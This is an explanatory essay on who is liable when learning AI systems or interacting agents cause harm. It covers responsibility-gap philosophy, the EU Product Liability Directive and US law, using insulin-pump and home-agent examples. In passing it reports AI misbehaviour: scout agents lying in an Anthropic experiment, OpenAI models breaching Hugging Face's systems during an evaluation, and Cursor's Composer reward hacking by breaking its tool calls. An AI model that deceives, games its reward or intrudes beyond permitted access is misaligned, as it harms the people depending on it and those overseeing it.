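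Newer models are better at noticing unreliable sources. Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, without warning it that any might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the share of correct choices stayed near 85% with Mythos 5 but fell to 62% with the Sonnet models. Lying also carries less risk for an agent than for a person, who might be remembered for it. Anthropic says agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose", and their owners can replace them with fresh copies under new names.

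### Few documented cases between companies

There are very few documented cases of agents from different companies harming each other or anyone else while doing their ordinary work. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare, and that most of those in use were tightly controlled. Anthropic says behaviour it saw in real use inspired its experiment with the three languages, but does not describe that behaviour. In August 2026, James Robinson, the security chief of Netskope, still described such collisions as a future problem in Alspach's *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be ‘Very Ugly’* (2026). He worried that six agents might respond to the same security incident at once.

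The best-known encounter was an intrusion in July 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that models OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and that Hugging Face's security team and agents detected and stopped them.

The shortage of cases is only weak evidence that such harm is rare. Many agents with different owners already interact. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. A company normally has records of its own agent's actions but not of the instructions given to another company's agent. If two agents kept undoing each other's work, each company might see only a task that took unusually long, so neither would have a reason to report an incident.

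## Who is liable when a learning system, or several together, cause harm

If two companies' agents cause damage together, each company may truthfully say that its own agent worked as intended. The maker of a single learning system can say that the system learned the harmful behaviour after it was sold. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone deserves blame in such cases. Courts have to decide who pays, and a new European law settles much of that question for injuries and property damage.

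### A robot dog that learns to gallop

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Nobody programmed it to gallop, but it tries out different ways of walking and finds that galloping saves its battery. One day it runs into a small child and injures him.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
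2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do, because its behaviour keeps changing with its surroundings.
3. The owner has no such control either, so it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. But no manual can describe how a learning machine will behave next month. Matthias added that mistakes are part of learning by trial and error. A lift that learns this way has to try some bad routines to find good ones, so it may leave a passenger waiting for half an hour.

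Matthias called the result a *responsibility gap*. He thought society could not give up learning machines to avoid it, because fixed programs cannot handle tasks as complex as medical diagnosis or traffic control.

### Releasing an unpredictable machine is a choice

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) describes a strong counterexample to the claim that responsibility requires control. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control over the car at that moment, but most people would still hold the driver responsible, because they knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, a company chooses to sell a robot that changes its own gait. The company cannot know when the robot will hit someone, but it can easily foresee that this might happen.

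Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says a lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the executive's long wait. The distinction matters in philosophy, but a victim may be content to hold the maker responsible for the sale.

The counterexample works only when people could have foreseen the harm, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that a responsibility gap may remain when they could not. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends partly on how broadly it is described. Cursor might not have foreseen that Composer would break its own tool calls, but it could have foreseen that the model would exploit some flaw in its reward. As developers publish more cases of reward hacking, it becomes harder for any of them to claim that they could not have foreseen it.

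Makers also have some control. Sony, for example, could limit the dog's indoor speed, whatever the dog learned. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is fair to blame a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour.

Matthias's best reply is that human supervision is often impossible. A program that detects lung cancer is useful in a remote area because no pathologist is available to approve each diagnosis. But the maker could still review the program's results each month and limit what it may learn.

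Some philosophers accept that there may be nobody to blame but deny that this is a serious problem. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, whereas this is disputed for AI.

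### Four gaps, or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has run together four different problems.

- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame for the harm, as when no individual could have predicted or prevented a self-driving car's crash.
- **Moral accountability.** People cannot explain their own decisions to those affected. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient why a program suggested a diagnosis.
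- **Public accountability.** Officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor won't disclose how its software allocates welfare benefits.
- **Active responsibility.** Engineers and managers don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. A court can order a company to compensate a patient even if no doctor can explain the diagnosis, and a rich company may treat compensation as a routine expense. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want somebody involved in designing or using the system to understand its limits and to know that they may have to answer for what it does. A company would struggle to name that person if it retrained its model every few hours and nobody studied the changes.

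*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, by the philosopher Daniel Tigard, argues that technology creates no gap in responsibility, because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include new technological entities. This is more convincing about people than about machines. People do adapt their ideas of who is responsible for what, but blaming a current AI system achieves little, because blame and punishment cannot affect it.

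Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that there is too much responsibility, not too little. He uses the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. With a self-driving lorry, this could include its engineers, testers and users. But they could answer with just an apology and an assurance that they took care, which would not cover a victim's medical costs.

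### The problem of many hands

Responsibility is also hard to assign when many people each contribute a little. Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In government, so many officials shape decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson preferred to ask what each person had caused and done willingly, and rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing, where people also avoid responsibility by blaming the computer or treating bugs as inevitable.

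*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the difficulty of dividing blame with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made it unstable. Several people were at fault, so there was no responsibility gap, but it was hard to work out how much each was to blame.

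The two problems combine when several people contribute and none does anything wrong. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. The car crashes only because it speeds up in one of these gaps while the tyres have less grip on a wet road. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, since neither caused a separate part of it, but this does not settle who should pay for it.

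### What the new European law covers

Product liability avoids much of this argument because victims don't have to show that anyone was at fault. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament summary, *Liability for defective products*), and member states must write it into national law by the same date (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Older products stay under the old rules, so courts won't interpret the new ones for some time.

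A claimant must prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

- **Software.** Software is a product even if it runs in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a business, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.
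- **Learning.** Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects a product's safety. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm.
- **Later defects.** A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still supply updates has kept control.
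- **Other products.** Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with this one.

Matthias argued that unpredictable behaviour excused the maker, but under the directive's provision on learning, the decision to allow such behaviour is a reason for liability.

If a system's learning amounts to a "substantial modification", the law treats the result as a new product from that moment. This restarts the ten-year period after which most claims expire. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. A system that learns a little every day may have no obvious date on which the modification became substantial.

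One defence still leaves a small responsibility gap. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Showing that its own engineers missed the defect is not enough. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product.

The law's largest limitation is the kind of damage it covers. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The law excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, which could help someone who became ill after long conversations with a chatbot, if they could prove that the conversations caused the illness. But financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy don't count by themselves. Drivers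 who overpaid for petrol because of pricing software could not use this law, nor could people stopped unfairly by biased patrols.

They would have to rely on other laws, such as contract, negligence, discrimination or competition law. In a negligence claim, the victim normally has to prove that somebody was at fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier by giving victims access to evidence and, in some cases, presuming that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

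### Help with proof

A victim rarely has the records needed to show what went wrong inside a learning system. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, and the court can require the manufacturer to present it in an understandable form. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, including a legal requirement that the product be able to keep logs.

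If the evidence is still so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The directive's introductory text mentions machine learning as a reason for such difficulty, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### An insulin pump that stops sounding its alarm

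Suppose Anna buys an insulin pump in 2027. It sounds an alarm when her blood sugar falls too low, and it learns from her responses. Anna often silences false alarms at night, which happen when she lies on the sensor. After four months the pump has learned to ignore low readings at night. One night her blood sugar does fall too low, the pump stays silent, and she has a seizure and breaks her arm. She loses €20,000 in earnings and medical costs.

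Anna would probably recover her losses. The alarm is a safety product, and courts must consider such a product's failure to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by proving that the alarm worked on the day of sale, because it can still update the pump. Neither regulatory approval nor a warning in the manual that the alarm adapts would by itself defeat her claim. Her employer, which lost a €50,000 contract while she was away, could not claim under the directive.

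To show that learning caused the silence, an expert could feed that night's sensor readings into two versions of the software, one as the manufacturer sold it and the other as it was on the night. If the original sounds an alarm at 2:10 and the later version doesn't, the learned change is the likely cause. This requires:

- the sensor readings and alarms, with their times
- a copy of the original software and its settings
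- a copy of what the pump had learned by that night
- a dated record of earlier changes and the events that led to them.

The manufacturer might argue that Anna would have slept through the alarm anyway. But if the logs show that she usually silenced alarms within a minute, that would be evidence that she would have woken. Her habit of silencing alarms, from which the pump learned the wrong response, would then support her claim.

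If the pump went on learning after the accident and kept only its latest settings, this test would be impossible. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but for medical devices this duty starts only in August 2028. If no other law required the logs, Anna would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

She could lose if the fault came from software that someone had installed without the manufacturer's consent. A court could also reduce her compensation if she had carelessly ignored an update that would have fixed the alarm.

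### Two agents and a frozen pipe

Ben has a weekend house with two AI agents from different firms. One manages the heating, letting the empty house cool and then warming it quickly before the pipes can freeze. The other saves money by postponing any large use of electricity while prices are high. On a very cold night, the heating agent requests power, the electricity agent postpones the request, and the heating agent waits an hour before trying again, as its designers intended. This repeats until morning. A pipe freezes and bursts, causing €12,000 of damage.

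Ben's experts could rebuild the night in a simulation and run it 100 times with each set-up, since agents built on language models don't always respond the same way. The results in the table are invented.

| Heating | Electricity agent | Runs in which the pipe freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as it was that night | As it was that night | 94 |
| Agent as it was that night | Removed | 2 |
| Simple thermostat | As it was that night | 3 |

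The simple thermostat keeps the house at a steady temperature, so it never needs enough power at once for the electricity agent to intervene. The results are strong evidence that the two agents caused the damage together, but they don't show that either one was defective.

For that, Ben would have to argue that the agents did not provide the safety people can expect. Perhaps a heating agent should warn its owner when a house is close to freezing, and perhaps an electricity agent should never block heating during a frost. Both firms sell their agents for connected homes, so they should have expected each agent to operate alongside products like the other. Showing that an agent worked as designed is no defence if the design was unsafe.

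If both agents were defective, Ben could claim the full €12,000 from either firm, and the firms could then settle their shares between themselves. If only one was defective, its maker would owe the full amount, even if the other agent contributed to the damage. If neither was defective, perhaps because nobody could have expected the two to interact in this way, Ben would recover nothing under the directive. Member states may set up compensation funds for victims in his position but don't have to.

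Ben would also recover nothing under the directive if the agents had only run up a €12,000 electricity bill, because that is a purely financial loss. Most losses from trading and purchasing agents are also purely financial, so the directive doesn't cover them either.

The simulation needs both firms' records of every request and reply, the temperatures, and each agent's version and stored memory. The firms' clocks also need to be synchronised, or nobody can tell which agent was reacting to the other. The directive's disclosure rules apply to the parties in a case and leave access to other companies' records to national law. Ben therefore has a reason to sue both firms even if he suspects only one.

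### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, and state law governs most claims. It is not settled whether software counts as a product. In a case over the suicide of a 14-year-old user of the chatbot app Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product-liability claims about the app's design could go ahead. The parties later agreed to settle, so there was no final ruling. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This rules out a defence much like Matthias's argument, but claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

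Many states judge a product's design as it was at the time of sale and ask whether a safer alternative was reasonable. Anna would argue that the pump was defective from the start because nothing stopped it from learning to silence its alarm. A fixed minimum level that always triggered the alarm would have been a cheap alternative. However, if the pump had gone through the FDA's most demanding approval process, federal law would block many such claims. Federal law gives much less protection to the makers of most AI devices, which the FDA cleared as equivalent to earlier devices.

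How much Ben recovered could depend on where he lived. Suppose a jury put his loss at $12,000 and assigned 70% of the responsibility to the heating firm, which had gone bankrupt, and 30% to the electricity firm. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, he would receive $3,600. Under the European directive, if both firms were liable, he could recover the whole amount from the electricity firm.
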